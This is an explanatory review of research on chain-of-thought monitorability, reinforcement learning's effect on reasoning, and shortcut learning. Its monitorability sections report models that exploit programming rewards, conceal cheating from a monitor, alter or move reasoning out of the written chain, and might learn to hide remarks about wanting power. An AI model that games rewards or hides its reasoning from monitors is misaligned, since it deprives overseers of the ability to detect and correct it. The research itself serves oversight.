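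The reward in these experiments did not score the reasoning. Training changed the models' outputs, but their reasoning still described the task as the instructions did. Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward seems to favour. They collect rollouts with high and low rewards, have another language model guess the rule behind the scores, and add the guess to the prompt during training. This raised their two monitorability scores by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. The method requires no prior knowledge of the flaw in the reward, but the second model must be able to infer it from the rollouts.

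A common safeguard in training, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, may cause a model's written reasoning to diverge from its output. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a programming task. Only the run with the penalty ended with reasoning that didn't match the output. This may be because the starting model would rarely write about cheating, so the penalty discourages such text even when the reward favours cheating. The researchers call the investigation preliminary.

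### When graders could read the reasoning

Developers have a stronger reason to worry when the reward depends on the chain of thought itself. If a grader marks a rollout down because the model wrote that it planned to cheat, the model can recover the lost reward by cheating less or by no longer writing about cheating. Many developers therefore try to avoid showing graders the chain of thought.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its training had exposed chains of thought to the language models that helped set the reward, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector and running it on past training. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the chains of thought in 8% of the reinforcement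 learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticized Anthropic for this but praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding it, which illustrates how little outsiders can verify.

OpenAI concluded that exposing the reasoning to its graders was unlikely to have done much harm. The graders gave similar rewards with and without access to the reasoning, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on that score. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded chains of thought for various properties, such as how confident they sounded. This did not substantially change the chains of thought at the amounts of training it tried.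 All but one of those experiments exposed more samples than the training of any released model had.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect on the graders but not a small one. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ, so the comparison could miss an influence on 1% of scores. Even that small an influence could affect a lot of training. If frontier training used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed, 1% of the exposed 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens.

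A narrow effect could also leave the overall monitorability score unchanged. In a hypothetical example from the review, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and receives a lower reward only in those cases. That would be 15 rollouts per million across the training run (the review gives 150, apparently a multiplication error). The model might learn to drop those remarks while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A monitor would probably still notice if the model tried to do something harmful, but the company would have lost an early warning about the model's goals. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such remarks at around 3%.

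Some of this pressure would remain even if graders never saw the reasoning. Rewards for outputs can change the reasoning's style, and OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on text from older ones, which could pass on the older models' habits. The reviewer thinks both effects could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

### Reasoning without written steps

Written reasoning becomes less informative if a network can do more of its reasoning before it writes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. It also reports a widespread worry that changes in training methods, data or scale could undo this advantage.

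GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, suggests that the worry was justified. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that monitoring works substantially less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra can do much more without any written reasoning. Some recent models, including Astra, can also alter their written reasoning.

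The cause is uncertain. Pretraining can give a network more facts and methods to use at once. A change of architecture can give it more computation for each token, as Astra's recurrent depth does by running layers repeatedly. Reinforcement learning can train it to reach answers directly, as it did on many of Yu's puzzles. According to the commentary, OpenAI attributes the change to greater general capability and says that neither the architecture nor direct pressure on the chain of thought was responsible. The commentary objects that OpenAI did not consider changes in the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how companies monitor their models. Settling the question would require training models that differ in only one of these respects, which would be very expensive at Astra's size.

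### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If outcome rewards don't keep the reasoning connected to the output, a developer could reward the connection directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes inserting a known influence into the prompt and giving the highest reward when the model follows it and says so in its reasoning. A rollout that does neither gets zero. The method uses GRPO, so a zero acts as a penalty when other rollouts in the group earn more. The model could therefore learn to follow the influence more often to earn the reward for disclosing it, unless another part of the training prevents this.

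Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid choosing an influence in advance. They reward reasoning for being informative about whatever the model goes on to produce. For each prompt $x$ the model writes $n$ chains $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with outputs $o_1,\dots,o_n$, and each pair earns

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right]$$

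where $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more probable after its own chain than after the others. Suppose there are two chains and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.5)=0.59$. If it has a probability of 0.9 after both, the reward is zero. The average of this reward estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, which is how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other once the prompt is known.

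The model could earn this reward with a private code, in which an innocent phrase stood for a particular kind of output. To discourage that, the researchers penalize the model for changing the outputs it produces after a given chain of reasoning. The informativeness reward applies only to the reasoning tokens, and the penalty applies only to the output tokens. The researchers also cap the reward for chains that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

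The first experiment tested whether the method could repair damage from earlier training. Training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning had lowered its rating on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. A language model gave the ratings, based on whether the text was readable and contained all the reasoning needed for the output. The new training recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, which the new training did not include, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

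A harder test started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass the visible tests of a programming task, fail the hidden ones and conceal this from a monitor.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that work | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
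| Reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the reward alone, about two-thirds of the programs neither cheated nor worked, so the penalty was important for preserving the model's abilities. With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less, which Anwar and colleagues call replacement. Only about ten percentage points came from the monitor catching more cheating, which they call revelation. The reward does not inherently favor either.

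They also report that the method improves models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded, making unsafe behaviour easier to predict and giving the reasoning more effect on the answer. But the reward compares a chain only with other chains for the same prompt. If a model needs written work to solve a problem and every attempt reaches the same short answer, all the chains predict that answer equally well and receive almost no reward. Causal importance would be high in that case, because it compares the full chain with a shortened one.

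## What reinforcement learning adds

Rewarding final answers can greatly raise a model's scores, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but researchers disagree about why. Training might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Greater consistency is useful because most people ask a question only once. But if training adds nothing else, the trained model can solve only the problems that the starting model could sometimes solve.

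### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, in which they gave trained models and their starting models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt (pass@1), but the starting models solved more when given hundreds, including nearly every problem that the trained models could solve. Problems that only the trained model solved made up at most 1% of the 2024 AIME and MATH-500. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mainly helps a model find solutions it already had, and can make it lose some of the rarer ones.

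Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose the starting model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving it at least once falls from 96% to 61%, because the trained model usually fails every attempt at the second problem.

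The trained model in this example can still solve both problems. Testing with a large $k$ shows what a model can solve within $k$ attempts, but no finite number of failures proves that the model can't solve a problem. If 256 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1.2% (the 95% confidence limit). A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 23% chance of hitting an AIME answer within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. When Wen and colleagues required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, their trained model kept its lead.

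### Finishing, reliability and reach

Pass@1 also depends on how long the model may write. Tests cut a model off after a fixed number of tokens and count an unfinished solution as wrong, so a model can score higher just by writing shorter solutions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures the size of this effect. It compares 20 publicly released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models, using eight attempts per problem at several token limits. All the starting models already wrote long chains of thought.

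Let $f$ be the share of attempts that finish within the limit and $c$ the share of finished attempts that are right, so that pass@1 is $f\times c$. The change from the starting model to the RL model then splits into two parts:

$$\text{finishing}=(f_{\text{RL}}-f_{\text{start}})\,c_{\text{RL}},\qquad\text{reliability}=f_{\text{start}}\,(c_{\text{RL}}-c_{\text{start}})$$

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, while the RL model finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right. Pass@1 rises from 42% to 67.5%. Under the formula, 22.5 points of the gain come from finishing more attempts and 3 from higher reliability. The formula counts the overlap between the two changes as part of finishing; counting it as part of reliability would make the split 21 and 4.5.

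The remaining part, *reach*, covers problems that the starting model couldn't solve. Let $U$ be the problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and $U'$ the problems on which the RL model did the same. For $n$ problems in total,

$$\text{reach}=\frac1n\Big(\sum_{q\in U}\text{pass@1}_{\text{RL}}(q)-\sum_{q\in U'}\text{pass@1}_{\text{start}}(q)\Big)$$

The subtraction corrects for luck, which affects both models. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts will still miss it eight times in a row about 17% of the time. Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the problems outside $U$, with an adjustment that makes the three parts add up to the total change.

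At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their solutions accounted for 82% of the change in scores. That figure includes losses as well as gains, because training under a generous limit led some models to write longer solutions, which then exceeded the test's limit. Giving the starting models more tokens produced much of the same benefit. On problems where the RL models had gained by finishing more often within 4,000 tokens, they scored 68%, while the starting models scored 44% at that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens.

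Results at each model's own training limit give a fairer picture. The table shows the average change on 300 physics problems, in percentage points.

| Models compared | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting models often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose starting models nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reliability rose in all 16 cases where the starting model nearly always finished. It also rose in all 16 when counting only the problems that both models finished at least seven times out of eight, though four of these rises could have been chance. The models had trained mostly on mathematics, so a small gain in physics means some of the benefit carried over to another subject.

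To see whether the RL models had learned new steps, Yang took 40 problems that a starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and its RL-trained version solved more often. A language model compared a right solution with a wrong one and named the step that made the difference. On 12 problems, only the form of the answer or the grading differed. On the other 28, the language model judged 26 steps decisive, and a second reading found all of them elsewhere in the starting model's attempts. The starting model had written 17 of them in failed attempts without carrying them through. In these cases, training made the model better at following up an idea it already had.

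Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The RL model had seemed to be the only one to solve 144 of the physics problems, but closer inspection confirmed this for only five.

But the limit of 2.1 points depends on a strict definition. If a starting model never solved a problem but ran out of tokens on even one of its eight attempts, the RL model's success on that problem counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain where the starting model usually finishes and a third where it doesn't. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the ones that the RL models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved by the starting model would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points.

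### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a model's output the gain from RL arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions using both the starting model and the RL model, comparing the two models' most probable tokens at every position. If the tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the starting model, and if not, they used the RL model's token. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

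The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the RL model's usual opening word. Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright", with no further help, raised pass@1 to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. That share is approximate, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the starting model's score varied from about 8% to 10% between runs. The later borrowed tokens added 5.2 percentage points.

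Most of those later tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Words such as "Wait", which often introduce a check, made up less than 3% of the changes in the successful solutions the researchers examined. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered pass@1 to 4.5%, because the rule interrupted sound and mistaken work alike.

A larger run shows the crossing curves, along with something that Yue and colleagues' comparison could not have revealed:

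| Share of AIME problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Starting model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The RL model lost its lead by 256 attempts, but the combination of the two models kept improving and led the RL model by 6.1 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). The combination's lead over the starting model was similar, but that interval just included zero. Choosing between complete answers from the two models did not have this effect. A mixture with 92% of its answers from the RL model solved 61.5% of problems. The combination's solutions were also more varied than the RL model's. Sixteen solutions to a problem had 9.7 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the RL model and 15.6 for the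 starting model. The RL model may therefore do poorly over many attempts because its range of approaches is narrow, while its individual choices remain useful.

The combined solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the 4% that were borrowed came to roughly 250 tokens per solution. A teacher who replaced one word in 25 of a student's proof could supply every idea in it. The experiment therefore shows where the two models differ, but not that the starting model already had the ability. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that makes the starting model favour the solutions to which it already assigns the highest probability. This recovered only 18% of the gain on MATH-500 and gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. That is some evidence against the idea that training merely sharpens existing preferences, although the method also made the model repeat itself and leave more problems unanswered.

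### Longer training and harder problems

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yang's comparison gives this limited support. ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science, produced two of the five new physics solutions that held up. But its average gain on physics at its training limit came entirely from finishing more answers, and across 16 models the number of training steps hardly correlated with the range of problems a model could solve.

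In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics and scored it both with and without a requirement to mark the final answer in a set format. The early gains came mostly from the format. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy without the format requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%. This was a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved the newly solved problems before. In a separate test on a related model, the starting model solved all 29 school problems that training had apparently fixed when it was given 64 attempts at each.

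Training longer won't help with a problem that the model never solves, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with three rounds of training. In each round, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the ones a model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of those problems, then ran GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. Across five models, average pass@256 on the AIME and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

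This is the largest expansion in any of these experiments, but some of it may come from models learning to write solutions short enough to finish within the token limit. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on one attempt and 16.7% within 256, whereas DeepSeek reports 86% for the same model, most likely because a tight token limit cut its solutions short. The paper's tables also give inconsistent values for several pass@1 scores. Since the teacher's solutions supplied the new ideas, the result is evidence for a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, not for reinforcement learning alone.

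Yang had less success with outside help. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems and supplied the missing set-up in five ways, including hints and a teacher's derivations. With four of these, the model's performance on new problems was not clearly better than with ordinary training, and with the fifth it learned to exploit the scorer. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised success on them from 10% to 28% but did not raise success on 293 other hard problems. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they provide little evidence about training on Cai and colleagues' scale.

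### Agents that search

An agent can use tools to get information that it couldn't get by more thinking alone. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for the director. A thousand separate attempts with one search each won't find the answer unless the model happens to know it.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured how success varied with the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, some of which needed searches that build on each other. They then tested it on 100 new questions of that kind, with five searches per attempt. With one attempt, the starting model scored 36.3% and the RL model 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the RL model solved 81 questions and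 the starting model 77. More attempts therefore favoured the RL model, the opposite of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found.

The RL model gained only five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Zhai and colleagues also claim the gains are beyond what the starting model could do with any number of attempts, but 64 attempts can't establish that. Their own analysis suggests that training made existing strategies more common and mainly changed how the model used what it had found. The comparison with imitation is stronger. A copy of the model fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the 100. The RL model solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed only one that the copy solved.

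*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that Databricks built on GLM 4.5 Air, an open model. Databricks trained the agent on two kinds of search task and reports improvements on four others. The agent seems to have learned fairly general search habits, but greater consistency could also explain its improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

The length of a task may matter more than whether it involves tools. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and training raises the success rate of each step from 60% to 90%. Each step only becomes more reliable, since the starting model could already do it within a few tries. But the starting model completes the whole job about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail, while the trained model completes it 12% of the time. In practice the trained model can do something new, although it has learned no new step. Studies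 of short mathematics problems and studies of long tasks can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same kind of training adds new abilities.

### Why random rewards can work

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, the reward may not have to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by about 21 percentage points, versus about 29 when the rewards were correct. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. These inaccurate rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama.

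Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, and their effects on a model should cancel out on average. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the change they nevertheless produce to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fifth and stops lowering it once it has fallen by a fifth. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which can never take effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1, while the lower limit of 0.72 can. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of such tokens slightly more than they lower it, and the model drifts towards what it already tended to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote program code as a way of reasoning, without running it. The share of its solutions that used code rose from 65% to more than 90%, and these solutions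 were correct more often than the others.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* When given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed the rest word for word more than half the time, while a Llama model did so for fewer than 4% of the problems. The Qwen model had evidently seen much of the test during pretraining, and it couldn't complete problems from a newer benchmark in the same way. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily and random rewards did not. Both explanations could be true, since a drift towards familiar text would also make a memorized answer easier to produce.

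Format can account for further gains. Du and colleagues found that training had strengthened a few internal features linked to layout, such as breaks between steps. When answers had to be in the required format, artificially strengthening those features in the starting model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy without that requirement changed much less. A training method that improves an older Qwen model on an older benchmark may have taught it very little mathematics. Testing the model on new problems and comparing it with one trained on random rewards would help show how much it had learned.

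### How much the starting model decides

For models that have already learned to write long chains of thought, reliability seems to depend mostly on the starting model. The five main starting models in Yang's study were right on 85% to 91% of the MATH-500 problems they finished within 16,000 tokens, but on 21% to 56% of the physics problems. Reinforcement learning added about three percentage points in physics, far less than the differences among the starting models.

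Reinforcement learning can improve a model much more when it starts straight from pretraining. It nearly doubled the pass@1 of Zhang and colleagues' model and raised R1-Zero's fivefold. The ability was partly there already, since Zhang and colleagues' starting model solved 62% of the problems when it had 256 attempts. But a user can't pick the right answer out of 256, so much of a model's reliability comes from turning occasional successes into regular ones. The starting model also affects which habits the reward will strengthen, as the threshold of 1/3 showed in theory.

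The closest comparisons between trained models and their starting models mostly use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest in Yang's study has 32 billion. Bigger models may gain more new ability. In Yang's comparison, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had a higher reach in physics than any smaller one. But some of that reach came from a strict answer checker, and the largest model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 under a more lenient judge. Outside researchers can't repeat these comparisons on the leading commercial models, which are far larger, because they don't have access to the starting models.

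## High accuracy without the general rule: logic puzzles, multiplication and altered problems

A model can score almost perfectly on problems like those it trained on without having learned the general rule for solving them, because other rules give the same answers on those problems. Researchers test which rule a model has learned by changing the problems in ways that keep the correct method the same.

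### Many rules fit the same data

Some tiny logic puzzles have three statements, A, B and C. A is true, and the question is whether C follows. Each puzzle includes some subset of six possible rules (A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B), so there are 64 puzzles. C follows if the subset includes A→C, or both A→B and B→C.

Suppose a training set contains 40 of the 64 puzzles with their answers. A yes-or-no function that matches all 40 can give any answers to the other 24, so 2<sup>24</sup> functions, or nearly 17 million, fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them is right on all 64 puzzles. They all have the same training accuracy, so which one a model learns depends on how the training works.

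Some of the wrong functions are also very simple. The table shows how often C follows when the rules are drawn at random.

| Number of rules | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in which C follows | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

A program that answers "yes" whenever a puzzle has at least three rules, without reading them, is right 85% of the time when every number of rules is equally common. But if someone chose puzzles with one to four rules so that half the answers at each number were "yes", the program would be right only half the time.

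Gradient descent can easily find this kind of shortcut. It changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and basing the answer more on the number of rules reduces the error immediately. Chaining A→B with B→C requires several parts of the network to work together, and improving one part may not help until the others are in place. Once the count predicts most of the answers, less error remains to push the network towards the real rule.

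### Logic puzzles that a network could solve but didn't

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ran a larger version of this experiment. Their puzzles, called SimpleLogic, use 5 to 30 adjectives. A puzzle might contain the fact that Alice is happy and the rule that anyone happy and careful is kind, and the solver must decide whether Alice is kind. Each rule has one to three conditions, and a solution takes up to six steps.

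The researchers used BERT, a language model from 2018, to label each puzzle true or false without writing any reasoning. Before training it, they set its weights by hand so that each reasoning layer applied every rule whose conditions were already met. This version solved every puzzle, which showed that BERT could carry out the correct procedure. Any failure after training would therefore be a failure to learn the procedure.

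The researchers then generated puzzles in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives are true. The answer-first method decides at random which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with that choice. Both methods can produce every possible puzzle, but they produce some puzzles more often than others. Each method supplied 560,000 puzzles for training and testing, spread evenly over the numbers of steps.

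| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Accuracy at 0 steps | At 3 steps | At 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds of puzzle did not solve the problem. The network scored 95.6% on new six-step puzzles from the mixture, but 55.2% on puzzles made after the researchers adjusted the answer-first method to allow more alternative proofs.

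Part of the explanation is the number of rules. In the rule-first collection, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so almost any natural collection of such puzzles will show the same pattern.

To check whether BERT relied on the count, Zhang, Li and colleagues built a rule-first collection with equal numbers of true and false answers at each count up to 80. The original network scored 88.3% on six-step puzzles from this collection, compared with 95.5% on ordinary rule-first puzzles. A network trained on the balanced collection did better on the answer-first puzzles too, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3%. Removing one shortcut helped, but the network still hadn't learned the general procedure.

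Removing every shortcut would be impractical. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also predict the answer, and combinations of cues predict it better than any one alone. If puzzles with a given set of cues have the answer "true" with probability $p$, balancing them by discarding surplus true ones requires generating at least $1/(2(1-p))$ times as many puzzles as are kept. For puzzles with 15 facts, $p$ is 0.908 and the factor is about 5.5. The factor rises to 20 for puzzles that also have a certain average rule length, and to about 56 if they also have 58 rules.

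In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that unsound deduction results from training for good performance on a distribution of problems. They want researchers to aim instead for *exact learning*, which requires a correct answer to every possible input. SimpleLogic illustrates the difference, since the same network performs almost perfectly on one distribution of problems but falls far short of exact learning. Nobody can test every input, even for puzzles with 30 adjectives, so exactness would have to come from a proof about the trained system or from an outside check on each answer, as Lean provides for formal proofs.

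### What forms inside a network that learns two-step facts

Researchers have also looked inside networks to see which rule they learned. To say when Barack's wife was born without writing anything down first, a model has to retrieve the fact that his wife is Michelle and then her birth year, 1964. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers on an invented version of this task, which they call composition. The data included 2,000 entities, 40,000 single facts and many two-step conclusions.

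The researchers trained the network on every fact, but they left 5% of the facts out of the two-step conclusions in the training data. They could then test the network separately on new combinations of the other facts and on combinations of the excluded facts.

The network fitted the training data after about 14,000 updates. Until then, it had never got more than 9.2% of the new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Such delayed improvement, long after a network has memorized its training data, is called *grokking*. But on combinations of reserved facts, accuracy stayed at zero through 2 million updates.

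Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how much the network has to store. With 273,600 two-step conclusions in the training data, memorizing everything means storing about 313,600 items. A network that retrieves one fact and then another needs to store at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but training also mildly penalizes large weights, which gradually moves the network toward the solution that stores less.

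If this is right, adding more two-step conclusions per fact should speed up the change, because the network has more to memorize. The experiments supported this: with 18 conclusions for every fact that could appear in them, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the dataset without changing this ratio did not have the same effect. A network can therefore move from a shortcut to a more general solution if training continues long enough and the shortcut requires a lot of memorizing.

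The network failed on the reserved facts because of where it stored its knowledge. By altering internal values and watching how the answer changed, the researchers found that the lower layers retrieved the first fact (the wife) and the upper layers retrieved the second (her birth year). An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training did not lead the network to store the reserved facts there, because no training example used them in a second step.

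Comparing two people's ages also takes two facts, but the same kind of network succeeded at this task with reserved facts. It retrieved both ages in parallel in the lower layers, then compared them in the upper layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, and the reserved facts were already stored there.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed this account by mixing reserved and ordinary facts in the same question. Their network eventually learned to handle a reserved fact in the first step but consistently failed with one in the second. They also found that on one-step questions, the lower layers work out the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. Practising single facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to use those facts in a second step. When the researchers trained the upper layers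 on the reserved facts directly, feeding in internal values in place of words, performance on the failed combinations improved substantially.

A simpler remedy is to use the same layers twice. Wang and colleagues gave the first four and last four layers the same weights, so that both steps could use the same stored facts. Accuracy on reserved facts rose, though much more slowly than on new combinations of ordinary facts. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ran a four-layer network repeatedly over its own output. The network never learned to combine reserved facts with a single run, but it learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two runs, and about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two runs, failed completely.

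Further runs at test time also let Kohli and colleagues' networks follow longer chains of facts than they had trained on, but too many runs made the answers worse. Their experiments used tiny networks and invented facts, so they don't show how much recurrent depth, a commercial version of the same idea, helps a model the size of GPT-6 Astra.

### Multiplication and its middle digits

Multiplication has a general rule that children learn. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. The researchers also fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. It failed in the same way when trained on fully worked solutions. The researchers then spent $90,000 on much longer training to see whether grokking would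 occur, and it didn't.

Some digits of a product can be found without the full method. A number ending in 7 times a number ending in 8 always ends in 6, and the first digits of the two numbers usually give a good idea of how the product begins. The middle digits are harder. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, then digit $c_k$ of the product and the carry $r_k$ are

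$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j,\qquad c_k=(s_k+r_{k-1})\bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\Big\lfloor\frac{s_k+r_{k-1}}{10}\Big\rfloor$$

For 12 × 34, the sums are $s_0=2\times4=8$, $s_1=1\times4+2\times3=10$ and $s_2=1\times3=3$. The first gives the digit 8, the second gives 0 with a carry of 1, and the third plus the carry gives 4, so the product is 408.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers and tracked its progress on each digit of the product.

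| Digit of the product, from the right | Digit products added at that place | Progress in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | Learned early |
| 2nd | 2 | Learned early |
| 3rd | 3 | Learned later |
| 4th | 4 | Never learned |
| 5th | 3 | Never learned |
| 6th | 2 | Never learned |
| 7th | 1 | Never learned |
| 8th | None, only a carry | Learned early |

The network and a larger one with 12 layers each got less than 1% of whole products right. The 7th digit shows that carries add to the difficulty, along with the number of digit products at a given place, since its value depends on carries from all the places to its right. By the end of training, all the remaining error came from the middle digits, but the updates from that error no longer improved them.

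The same small architecture reached 100% when Bai and colleagues began with written working and gradually removed it during training. This network had learned to store products of pairs of digits and retrieve them later. Another network, trained without written working, succeeded when the researchers also trained it to predict the running total at each place. As with SimpleLogic, a network could represent the correct method but did not learn it when trained only on answers. Size may still matter more than the 12-layer test suggests, because a 2-billion-parameter model reached 95% in earlier work that Bai and colleagues cite.

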